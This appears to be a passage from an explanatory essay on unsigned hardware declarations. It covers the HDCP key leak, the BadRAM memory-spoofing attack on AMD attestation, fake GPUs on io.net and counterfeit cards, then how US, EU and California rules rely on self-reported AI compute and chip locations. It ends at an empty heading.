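In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the keys of 40 devices with suitably varied identifiers are enough to recover the matrix in seconds on a desktop computer, because HDCP derives the keys from it by simple addition. Anyone with the matrix could decrypt protected video, impersonate any device and create keys for new ones. HDCP can blacklist compromised devices, but that would be useless against someone who could always create another identity.

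The licensing body also sold the keys in bulk, at $16,000 for 10,000 sets, which is 250 times as many as the attack needed. Crosby and colleagues concluded that the body was in effect selling much of its master secret to every licensee.

HDCP's designers had told Crosby and colleagues that it had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip. The team estimated that a secure design using standard cryptography would need fewer than 30,000, and recommended replacing HDCP with one. They also considered a smaller repair, in which the licensing body would sign each device's identifier. This would stop people making up identifiers for new devices, but anyone with the matrix could still work out an existing device's secret keys and copy its signed identifier, so the signature would not prove which device was connected.

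The warning had little visible effect. *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post written about five years later at CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, found no sign that Hollywood had changed its plans. The *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025), kept by the web standards body W3C, lists four more revisions of version 1 that the licensing body issued between June 2003 and July 2009.

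In September 2010, somebody posted the matrix online. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed within days that it was genuine. In *The master key* (2024), a talk at the hacker conference 38C3, the speakers said that they had derived the matrix from public sources and cheap hardware and then published it.

*Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post from CITP, says that the key's publication destroyed both of HDCP's protections. An eavesdropper could decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that passed as licensed. But the post predicted that consumers would hardly notice and that mainstream manufacturers would go on buying licences. Intel similarly told reporters, in remarks that TechSpot quotes, that hundreds of licensees would continue to use HDCP and that there were legal remedies against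 anyone who sold a device exploiting the key. HDCP's protection would therefore depend on contracts and copyright law instead of cryptography.

### Certificates in version 2

By then the licensing body already had a better design. *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (Digital Content Protection LLC, 23 October 2008) defines version 2.0 and predates the master key's appearance online by nearly two years, so the key's publication can't have prompted the new design. The 2001 cryptanalysis might have, but in *How is HDCP implemented?* Digital Content Protection LLC gives the reason as the need to support compressed video and wireless links.

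In version 2.0, each receiver has its own RSA private key and a certificate in which the licensing body vouches for the receiver's identifier and public key. The licensing body keeps the signing key and doesn't mix it into the keys it gives out, so someone who extracts the private keys from 40 receivers can impersonate those 40 but can't sign a certificate for another one. The design still has one shared secret, a 128-bit constant that every licensed manufacturer receives.

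Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (August 2012), a cryptanalysis of version 2.1, found further flaws in the protocol despite its better keys. The licensing body's first specification for version 2.2 is dated 21 December 2012.

The HDCP 2.3 specification for HDMI is dated 28 February 2018. According to Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, HDCP still uses the DDC wires over HDMI, so a receiver's signed certificate and its unsigned EDID travel along the same pair. A website can now also check which HDCP protection is available before it sends a film, using a function for which W3C maintains the list of versions.

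EDID and HDCP shared a cable and many manufacturers, but only HDCP got authentication, because only HDCP had to guard against the user. The person who plugs in a monitor wants its EDID to be right. With HDCP, that person owns both the player and whatever is connected to it, and would benefit from a recorder that poses as a monitor and copies the film. The recorder might show a perfect picture, and the film's owner, who isn't in the room, couldn't take the copy back.

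This is a single case, and copying may not fully explain it. CITP's post on the leak describes HDCP as "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". But even on that reading, an unlicensed manufacturer would have a motive to deceive, since it would save money by passing its devices off as licensed.

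## What happens when a false declaration pays?

Hardly anyone gains from a false EDID, but a false declaration about memory or GPUs could be worth a lot of money to somebody. Like a monitor, a memory module carries an unsigned declaration, stored in a small chip called SPD (Serial Presence Detect). In December 2024, researchers at KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, an attack that falsified this declaration and led AMD's server processors to sign false reports about the software they were running. Eight months earlier, io.net, a marketplace for computing power, had announced that huge numbers of fake GPUs were trying to join its network.

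### The declaration on a memory module

The SPD chip sits beside the module's main memory chips and stores the module's size, speed, serial number and date of manufacture. heise online's *BadRAM* describes it as a kind of digital data sheet that modules have carried since the end of the 1990s. When a computer starts, its BIOS (the built-in software that prepares the hardware before the operating system loads) reads the SPD and then sets up the memory controller, the part of the processor that directs each request to the right place in memory.

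A memory module's SPD data closely resembles a monitor's EDID. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, reprints the full BadRAM paper, which describes the SPD chip in detail. The BIOS reads the chip over a two-wire link, which on one recent generation of modules is I2C, as it is on monitors. The data includes check bytes that anyone can recompute, and nothing authenticates it. Before BadRAM, people had falsified SPD data to change a module's speed or to sell counterfeit memory.

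JEDEC, the industry body that sets the SPD format, requires manufacturers to write-protect the part that records the module's memory size. But the protection is meant to prevent accidents, so it has to be reversible, and someone holding the module can turn it off. Some manufacturers never turn it on. Many computers also stop software from writing to the SPD chip, but some makers let the owner disable this so that programs can control coloured lights on the memory modules.

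### Two addresses for one location

Suppose a module has only four memory locations, which the controller numbers in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the module's SPD falsely lists eight, the controller uses three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but the module ignores the first digit. A request for 101 therefore reaches the same location as a request for 001, although the processor treats them as separate locations. Engineers call such a pair of addresses aliases.

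Aliases can make a computer unstable, because two programs may overwrite each other's data. They also undermine security. A processor blocks a program from accessing address 001 by checking the address, so the program can still reach the same data through the alias 101.

That matters most in a cloud data centre, where one server runs "virtual machines" (simulated computers) for many customers. The cloud company's administrators can normally read and change everything on the server. AMD sells a protection called SEV-SNP for customers who don't want to trust those administrators. It encrypts each virtual machine's memory and blocks the cloud company's software from writing to it. It also provides attestation, a signed report from a device about its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. An SEV-SNP report includes a digest of the software the virtual machine started with. The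 customer compares this digest with the expected one before sending any private data.

With an alias, an attacker could write to the blocked memory. The encryption didn't prevent this, because an attacker can copy an encrypted value and put it back later without decrypting it. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) lists SEV-SNP's encryption as keeping data secret but not detecting whether the data is altered or out of date. The team used this gap to replay the digest of a genuine virtual machine while running a modified one. The processor then signed a report containing the genuine digest. The customer would have checked the signature, found it valid, and sent private data to software the attacker had changed.

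A signed report can therefore depend on an unsigned declaration. The customer relied on the processor's signature, but the processor depended on its memory rules, which depended on a memory map the BIOS had built from the SPD. The attacker didn't need to steal AMD's signing key or break the signature scheme.

### Access, cost and severity

A BadRAM attacker needs administrator control of the server and brief, one-time physical access to one of its memory modules. A dishonest employee of the cloud company or someone in the supply chain could get that access, and the attacker can do the rest remotely. The equipment costs about $10, whereas an earlier attack cited by Wilke used a $170,000 device that recorded memory traffic and had to stay attached to the server. A BadRAM module has no extra hardware for an inspector to find.

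These requirements would put off most criminals. But SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from the cloud company's own staff, who already have administrator control and can get into the building.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the flaw as CVE-2024-21944 and rates its severity 5.3 out of 10, or "medium". Wilke writes that the attack undermines all trust in SEV-SNP. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the score also reflects how hard an attack is. AMD rated the possible harm to the integrity of customers' data as high and the loss of confidentiality as none. The confidentiality rating seems too low, since a customer who accepts a false report may then hand over secrets.

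David Oswald, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence that anyone had used BadRAM outside the laboratory, according to The Record's *BadRAM*. This is only mildly reassuring, since a victim would see a server working normally and a report with a valid signature.

### AMD's fix and Intel's earlier check

The team informed AMD on 26 February 2024, and AMD asked them to keep the flaw secret until 10 December. AMD then published details of new firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, which checks for aliases whenever the server starts. AMD also added a bit, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, to the attestation report. The processor sets it only if the check has finished since the last restart and found no aliases, so a customer can refuse to use a server whose report lacks it. Oswald said in the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security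 fixes* that most cloud providers would have installed the update.

Testing every location in a large memory would take too long, but Wilke outlines a shortcut. The computer picks two addresses that differ in a single binary digit, writes a random value to the first and reads the second. If it gets the same value back, the module is ignoring that digit. In the four-location module above, a value written to 001 would also appear at 101. A module with 17 billion locations needs 34 binary digits, so a few dozen tests can replace billions. Wilke adds that a memory controller could use this method to determine a module's size without reading the SPD.

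Intel's two newer protections, Scalable SGX and TDX, already checked for aliases at start-up, and BadRAM failed against them. A practical solution therefore existed before AMD needed one. Wilke credits a researcher named Wojtczuk with suggesting in 2016 that false SPD data might create aliases, so the risk was already known too. Intel's older SGX didn't need the check to protect its data because its encryption detected altered or outdated values. An attacker could learn only which locations a program was writing to. But that stronger encryption covered at most 256 megabytes, far too little for a whole virtual machine, and the industry had moved away from it. The researchers couldn't test Arm's equivalent, which wasn't yet on sale.

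Signing the SPD data would have been a weaker fix than the start-up check, because an attacker could copy both the data and the signature from a larger module, as with EDID. The BIOS can also substitute its own data, as it does on some laptops that have soldered memory and no SPD chip. Wilke considers permanently locking the SPD chip, which would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still replace the chip. Testing the memory itself detects the false size in all these cases.

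However, the test runs only at start-up, and Wilke warns that modified hardware could behave normally during the test and misdirect requests afterwards. The team followed up in 2025 with an attack called Battering RAM, which needs physical access to the server's motherboard and, according to KU Leuven (2025), can leave no trace. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD announces no fix, saying that SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand this kind of attack.

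### The same false size, without touching the computer

The BadRAM team found two consumer memory modules on which the manufacturer had left the declared size unprotected. The modules didn't fit the team's servers, but they suggested that an attacker might be able to falsify the SPD with software alone. Collins, Chothia and colleagues did this on Windows computers in *Download More RAM* (2026).

University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) reports that a program with administrator rights could double a computer's apparent memory, restart the computer and switch off its antivirus software. Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sold at least one line of modules with no protection on the SPD chip. Together, these companies have 55% of the market for high-performance consumer memory, a figure that includes their protected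 modules. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2026 for computers that have Secure Boot turned on, and Corsair gave owners a way to lock their existing modules.

The attack also defeated the anti-cheating software that comes with some online games. Here, as with HDCP, the person with a motive to falsify the SPD may be the computer's owner. The game company relies on software running on the player's machine, but the player has full control of the memory inside it.

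### Rewards for declared GPUs

io.net launched its marketplace in November 2023. People with GPUs connect them to the network, and AI companies rent them. In February 2024 it announced a rewards programme for suppliers ahead of the launch of its own digital currency, as reported in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN protocol io.net unveils rewards program ahead of April token launch* (2024). Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wouldn't say at the time whether points would turn into currency, but suppliers had good reason to hope so.

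The programme's rules, *Season 1*, based a supplier's points on four factors: hours of work completed, internet speed, hours online and GPU model. Many consumer cards that cost less than $1,000 had a multiplier of 0.25, while NVIDIA's H100, at roughly $30,000, had a multiplier of 10. With the other factors equal, an H100 would count for 40 times as much as one of these cards. This was reasonable for suppliers who had paid for their hardware, but someone faking a GPU could declare an H100 instead of a cheap card at no extra cost.

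io.net divided the rewards in proportion to points, so honest suppliers stood to lose whatever the fakers gained. If honest suppliers had 1,000 points between them and somebody added 9,000 false ones, their share of the rewards would fall from 100% to 10%. The rules also had a multiplier, though a tiny one, for a "QEMU Virtual CPU". QEMU is a program that simulates a computer, so the list of rewarded hardware included a processor that exists only in software.

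Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the ways people reportedly faked GPUs on io.net. Some bought virtual GPUs from sellers who offered them for this purpose. Others exploited a leak of user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public list of devices. In both cases, io.net accepted a description of a GPU as evidence that the GPU existed. Software can read a real NVIDIA GPU's details through a library called NVML, but *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that this data can be forged or replayed. This is possible because the supplier controls the computer that sends the data.

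io.net did have an early defence. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* reports that the team sent heavy jobs to machines it already suspected and banned those that couldn't finish. The test worked because a fake GPU has no computing power, but it reached only the machines that had aroused suspicion.

### How many GPUs were real?

On 28 April 2024, io.net's CEO, Shadid, published an account of an attack on the company's network. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, some 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect about ten days earlier, and the company had spent several days trying to separate them from the real ones. The 1.8 million figure comes only from io.net.

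io.net's new security measures required suppliers to restart and update their software just as the company was recording who was due a reward. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that the number of active GPUs dropped from 600,000 to 10,000. The drop included honest suppliers who hadn't yet restarted, so not all of the 590,000 missing GPUs were fake.

Outsiders were already questioning io.net's GPU count. ChainCatcher's *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?* lists four different totals that Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, had found. The table compares them with the company's own figures.

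| Count | What it covered | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 million | Fake GPUs that tried to connect | io.net |
| 564,306 | Largest total for the network | Shkreli |
| 120,000 | Machines that io.net first considered verified, some of them fake | io.net |
| 69,415 | A total that Shkreli couldn't explain | Shkreli |
| About 12,000 | GPUs that io.net finally accepted as real, active and usable | io.net |
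| 11,107 | Manual count from the public list of devices | Shkreli |
| 7,648 | GPUs found while trying to set up a job | Shkreli |

If 12,000 is right, the largest total was about 47 times the number of GPUs a customer could use. Shkreli's two lowest counts give some support to the company's figure, but they aren't independent because they relied on io.net's own systems. Some of the missing GPUs may have been real but switched off. In reply to a claim that Shkreli might be launching a rival product, an io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had motives of his own, but such motives wouldn't explain why the company's totals disagreed with one another.

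io.net was the relying party here, and it had mixed incentives. Fake GPUs threatened to divert its rewards and disappoint its customers. On the other hand, a large network was good publicity. In February the company had advertised access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and in March it raised $30 million at a valuation of $1 billion. None of this proves that io.net ignored the fakes, but a company in its position has less reason to question a high count than a customer does.

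### The hourly puzzle

For the next round of rewards, in May 2024, io.net required every machine to pass a computing test. The test ran every six hours under the rules in *Season 2*, and a machine that failed it couldn't earn rewards. io.net's later guide, *Proof of Work*, describes an hourly version.

The test is a puzzle like Bitcoin's. The machine has to find a number for which a public calculation gives a result starting with enough zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, but io.net can check an answer with a single calculation. Suppose one number in a billion works. A chip that tries 500 million numbers per second will need about two seconds on average, and a chip that tries five million will need more than three minutes, so io.net can distinguish them by setting a suitable time limit.

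You can't identify a GPU's model from speed alone, because different models can solve the puzzle about equally fast. io.net also checks that the machine has as much graphics memory as it declares. A pass shows that enough computing power was available to answer, but not necessarily that it came from the declared chip.

io.net's test also burdens honest suppliers. It can occupy a machine for up to 15 minutes an hour, although io.net doesn't run it on machines that customers have hired. Genuine GPUs can fail the test because of an outdated driver, another program using the memory, or bad luck in the search for a number.

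*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* still treats hardware impersonation and idle "zombie nodes" as problems for networks like io.net, and it presents processor protections such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as a defence. Until AMD's 2024 fix, a network that relied on SEV-SNP for this would also have depended on the SPD chips in its suppliers' memory modules. Those suppliers have the administrator control and physical access that the BadRAM attack requires.

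### Graphics cards that report a dearer model

Counterfeiters have deceived buyers of single GPUs with the same kind of false declaration. In 2014 the German publisher Heise discovered that a wholesaler was selling old GeForce GT 440 cards as the newer, faster GTX 660. bit-tech's *Fake Nvidia GTX 660 boards appear in Germany* (2014) reports that somebody had changed the firmware so that the cards identified themselves as GTX 660s. The driver displayed the false name, but the cards scored less than a quarter as high as a real GTX 660 in a speed test. The wholesaler and its alleged supplier each denied responsibility at first, and the supplier later promised to recall any cards that fell short.

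bit-tech mentions a similar fraud with camera memory cards. The seller alters a 2-gigabyte card to report 32 or 64 gigabytes, and the buyer finds out when trying to store more than the card can hold. This is the same false statement as BadRAM's, an inflated memory size, but the seller simply wants a higher price.

GPU-Z, a program that displays information about graphics cards, later began detecting some counterfeits. Mott reports in *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards* that it puts "[FAKE]" in front of the card's name. Its developer, W1zzard, explained in a forum that GPU-Z flagged one user's card because the card's ID number belonged to a chip with 16 processing cores, but the chip itself reported a different design with 24. A counterfeiter can easily change the ID number in the firmware, but not the number of cores on the chip.

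A counterfeiter who only needs to fool a buyer until the payment goes through can use a convincing label without falsifying any data. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a supposed RTX 4090 on which somebody had mounted a chip from the previous generation, marked with the correct designation for a 4090. The card didn't work at all, so no program could examine it. An experienced repairer discovered the fraud under a microscope.

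### Comparing the cases

| | Motive | False statement | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Access to a customer's protected data | Memory is twice its real size | Researchers looked for the flaw | Memory test at start-up |
| io.net | A share of the rewards | GPUs that don't exist or are worse than declared | A surge in connections and conflicting totals | Regular computing puzzle |
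| Counterfeit cards | A higher sale price | A cheap GPU is a dearer model | Slow performance | Recalls, speed tests and checks of the chip |

All of these declarations overstate something, but only the people faking GPUs wanted anyone to value the extra capacity. BadRAM's attacker benefits from the false memory size because other parts of the computer depend on it. An analysis that asks only who might profit from exaggerating could easily miss this risk.

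The motive for a false declaration also affects how soon the victim finds out. The buyer of a counterfeit card wants speed, doesn't get it, and can complain, whereas a BadRAM victim gets a working server and loses something that no speed test measures. An unsigned EDID is good enough under four conditions, and the one that failed most completely here is that a false declaration is soon noticed.

AMD checked the original declaration against the behaviour of the memory, io.net against the speed of a calculation, and GPU-Z's developer against the design of a chip, all of which are harder to fake. None of them added a signature to the declaration itself. AMD's processor now signs the result of the memory test, but the SPD data remains unsigned.

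## Who reports AI computing capacity, and on whose word?

Suppliers on io.net had a reason to overstate their GPUs, but a company that reports to a government has more reason to understate its computing power than to overstate it. Under export controls, the main incentive is to lie about where the chips are or who is using them.

The table lists the main US and EU measures as they stood on 9 December 2026.

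| Measure | Who declares, and to whom | What they declare | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Owners of large clusters, to the Commerce Department | Location and total computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU) | Model developers, to the European Commission | That a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, to the public and the state | Safety plans, test results and incidents | In force |
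| Remote-access rule (US) | Exporters, to the Commerce Department | Who will use the chips | In force |
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Cloud companies outside the US, to NVIDIA | Identity and location of GPUs | Announced on 30 November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Commerce Department to decide | Whether exported chips have gone astray | Part of a defence bill before the House |

Of the measures already adopted, only NVIDIA's involves a signed report from the chip. The others rely on what people write in forms, with penalties for lying.

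### The American cluster report

In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and on large computing clusters, which are groups of machines connected to work on one task. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

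Reaching the threshold takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But the order didn't specify a number format or exclude sparse operations, and each of these choices can double a chip's peak. The owner of 30,000 such chips could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on which peak figure from the data sheet they used.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports regular. A company would have had to notify the department in any quarter in which it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce could then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The draft excluded sparse operations, which removed one of the ambiguities, and raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce expected no more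 than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

The government would have relied on the company's own answers as evidence. Both the order and the draft were based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand records and inspect premises, but neither set up routine inspections. A company that wilfully broke the rules would have risked a fine of up to $10,000, which would hardly have mattered next to the price of a 100,000-chip cluster, about $3 billion at roughly $30,000 per chip. Individuals would have risked more, since the Act allows up to a year in prison and the general law against lying to federal agencies allows up to five.

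President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. The later federal measures in the table cover exported chips, so they don't replace the duty to report a cluster inside the United States.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates models instead of clusters. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

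A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must also test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This work is expensive, so a developer whose model is slightly above the threshold has a motive to report a figure slightly below it, or not to notify the Commission.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask developers to estimate the total computation before a large training run begins, so the declaration starts as a forecast. An honest forecast can be wrong because the chips ran faster or the run lasted longer than expected, and a dishonest developer can later give the same explanations.

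The Act doesn't require evidence from the hardware. Developers have to keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources, training time and energy used. The Commission can demand this documentation, evaluate a model itself, and designate a model as a systemic risk even if the developer hasn't notified it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

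### Estimating training compute from hardware

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways of estimating the compute used in training. One of them starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips actually deliver. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 90 days, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

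10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is three times the European threshold. Now suppose the developer declares 5,000 chips at 25% utilisation:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 7,776,000 = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below the threshold. The developer needs both lies, because halving the reported chip count alone gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ and understating the utilisation alone gives 1.9 × 10²⁵. Neither lie is outlandish, but because the terms multiply, together they hide more than two-thirds of the compute.

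| Term | True | Declared | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 5,000 | Sales records, electricity bills or a visit, if the outsider knows the site |
| Peak FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | The maker's data sheet, if the chip model is known |
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% | Very little without the developer's logs |
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | The model's release date gives a latest possible end, but not the start |

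A utilisation of 25% wouldn't raise suspicion, since Reflection reported only 21% for the pretraining of Beam. But an outsider who knew the other three terms wouldn't need the utilisation figure. At full speed, 10,000 chips would do 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the developer could stay below the threshold only if utilisation were under 13%, which few developers would admit to.

The number of chips is therefore the most useful term to verify, but a visitor who counted 10,000 chips in the building still wouldn't know how many had been used for this model. The developer could say that only half were, and that the rest served customers. To check that claim, the visitor would need to know how each chip had been used for three months.

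#### Checking the hardware estimate against the model

The guidelines' other method starts from the model. Training a transformer, the most common design, takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of training data. Running the model forwards takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

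If the developer's model has 500 billion parameters and saw 10.4 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 500 billion × 10.4 trillion, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This agrees with the true hardware figure and exposes the false one. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only that part counts.)

A careful liar would also change the declared token count. Declaring 3.24 trillion tokens lowers the second estimate to 9.7 × 10²⁴, so the two methods agree again. The forger of the EDID block also had to make its parts match. If the developer publishes the model, outsiders can count its parameters but not its training tokens.

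The energy figure in the technical documentation could also be a check on the chip count. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips use 32.4 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, and 5,000 use half as much. An electricity bill would show the difference. But the AI Act lets a developer who doesn't know the energy use estimate it from the computing resources, and an estimate based on a false chip count would match that count instead of exposing it.

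The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 9.9 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that took nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵. The false declaration above is far outside this tolerance, but for a model close to the threshold, the Commission would struggle to tell a lie from a rough estimate.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the example would need 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

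A large developer has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It also sends the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and it normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. None of these documents has to include the number of operations or a list of clusters. The developer calculates the number of operations itself, and the state learns the result only indirectly, from whether the developer starts filing.

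The penalty for violating SB 53 can reach $1 million, which is small next to the cost of training such a model. But the law also protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers, which adds a source of evidence that the hardware formula lacks. An engineer who ran the training job knows how many chips it used and their utilisation.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which isn't yet in force.

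### Who is renting the chips?

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November.

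Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company is based where it has its headquarters, and "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

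A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. If the same chip does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 16,000, so TPP avoids much of the ambiguity in the 2023 order. It also leaves out utilisation and duration, the two terms in the training estimate that outsiders find hardest to check.

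The customer's identity is difficult to verify. The customer tells the data centre who owns it, the data centre relies on that when it tells the exporter who its customers are, and the exporter relies on the data centre when it decides whether it needs to apply to Commerce for a licence. A signed report from the chip wouldn't expose a front company, because a genuine chip in the right building runs the same computations whoever the customer is. The relevant evidence would be company registers, payments and contracts.

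An exporter can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. The penalties are also much heavier than under the 2023 order. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. For 750 chips at $30,000 each, the civil penalty would be $45 million.

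The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts out serving permitted customers needs a licence before it switches to restricted ones on this scale, even if it had no part in the original export. Centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Commerce counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work over a network as a single system. But a customer who rented 700 of these chips from each of two unlinked centres would be below the threshold at both, provided neither centre had other restricted customers. Someone would have to compare the two centres' records to notice that the customer had rented 1,400 chips in total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, so both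 may change.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Commerce sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Shipments to qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a reseller at International Computer Concepts. Rudometkin supports safeguards that remove "the bad players" but says that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance. More reliable evidence about chips and customers might spare some of them the delay, if Commerce accepted it in place of a blanket requirement.

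### NVIDIA as relying party

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool collects evidence of each GPU's identity and location, partly by having the chip sign a report about itself.

In December 2025, NVIDIA had presented the software as "opt-in". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with the tool to become official NVIDIA partners. Less than four weeks later, NVIDIA extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

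The government also relies on the records for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. NVIDIA also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they should be.

NVIDIA is well placed to check for missing GPUs because it knows what it has sold. If a cloud company bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 appear in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA can ask about the other thousand. A regulator who sees only the cloud company's list can't make that comparison. It is harder for NVIDIA too when the GPUs pass through server manufacturers and resellers, because it would also need their records.

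NVIDIA says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure that predates the new requirement. NVIDIA doesn't disclose what share of its customers' GPUs the tool covers. A smuggler also has a strong reason to keep a stolen GPU from being monitored.

Like io.net, NVIDIA has mixed incentives. It earns money from every GPU it sells, even if the buyer later smuggles it into China, but a scandal could lead Congress to close whole markets to the company. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, describes the new programme as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from the House.

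The requirement is a condition of business, not a law, so the likely penalty for refusing it or sending false records is losing access to NVIDIA's products. That could be worse than a fine for a company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, but the penalty deters only if NVIDIA is willing to cut off a paying customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of chip tracking. As introduced, the bill gave companies 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips. It also required exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved from its approved location.

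The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is slower and more flexible. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce chooses which kinds to require.

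Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals sent by the chip. The "company attestations" are written statements from a company, not signed reports from a device, as the technical term would suggest. If Commerce accepted these statements alone, a chip security law would rest on the same kind of self-declaration as the 2023 order. The dispute is mostly about the location signals, which are the toughest option.

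#### Can the industry do it?

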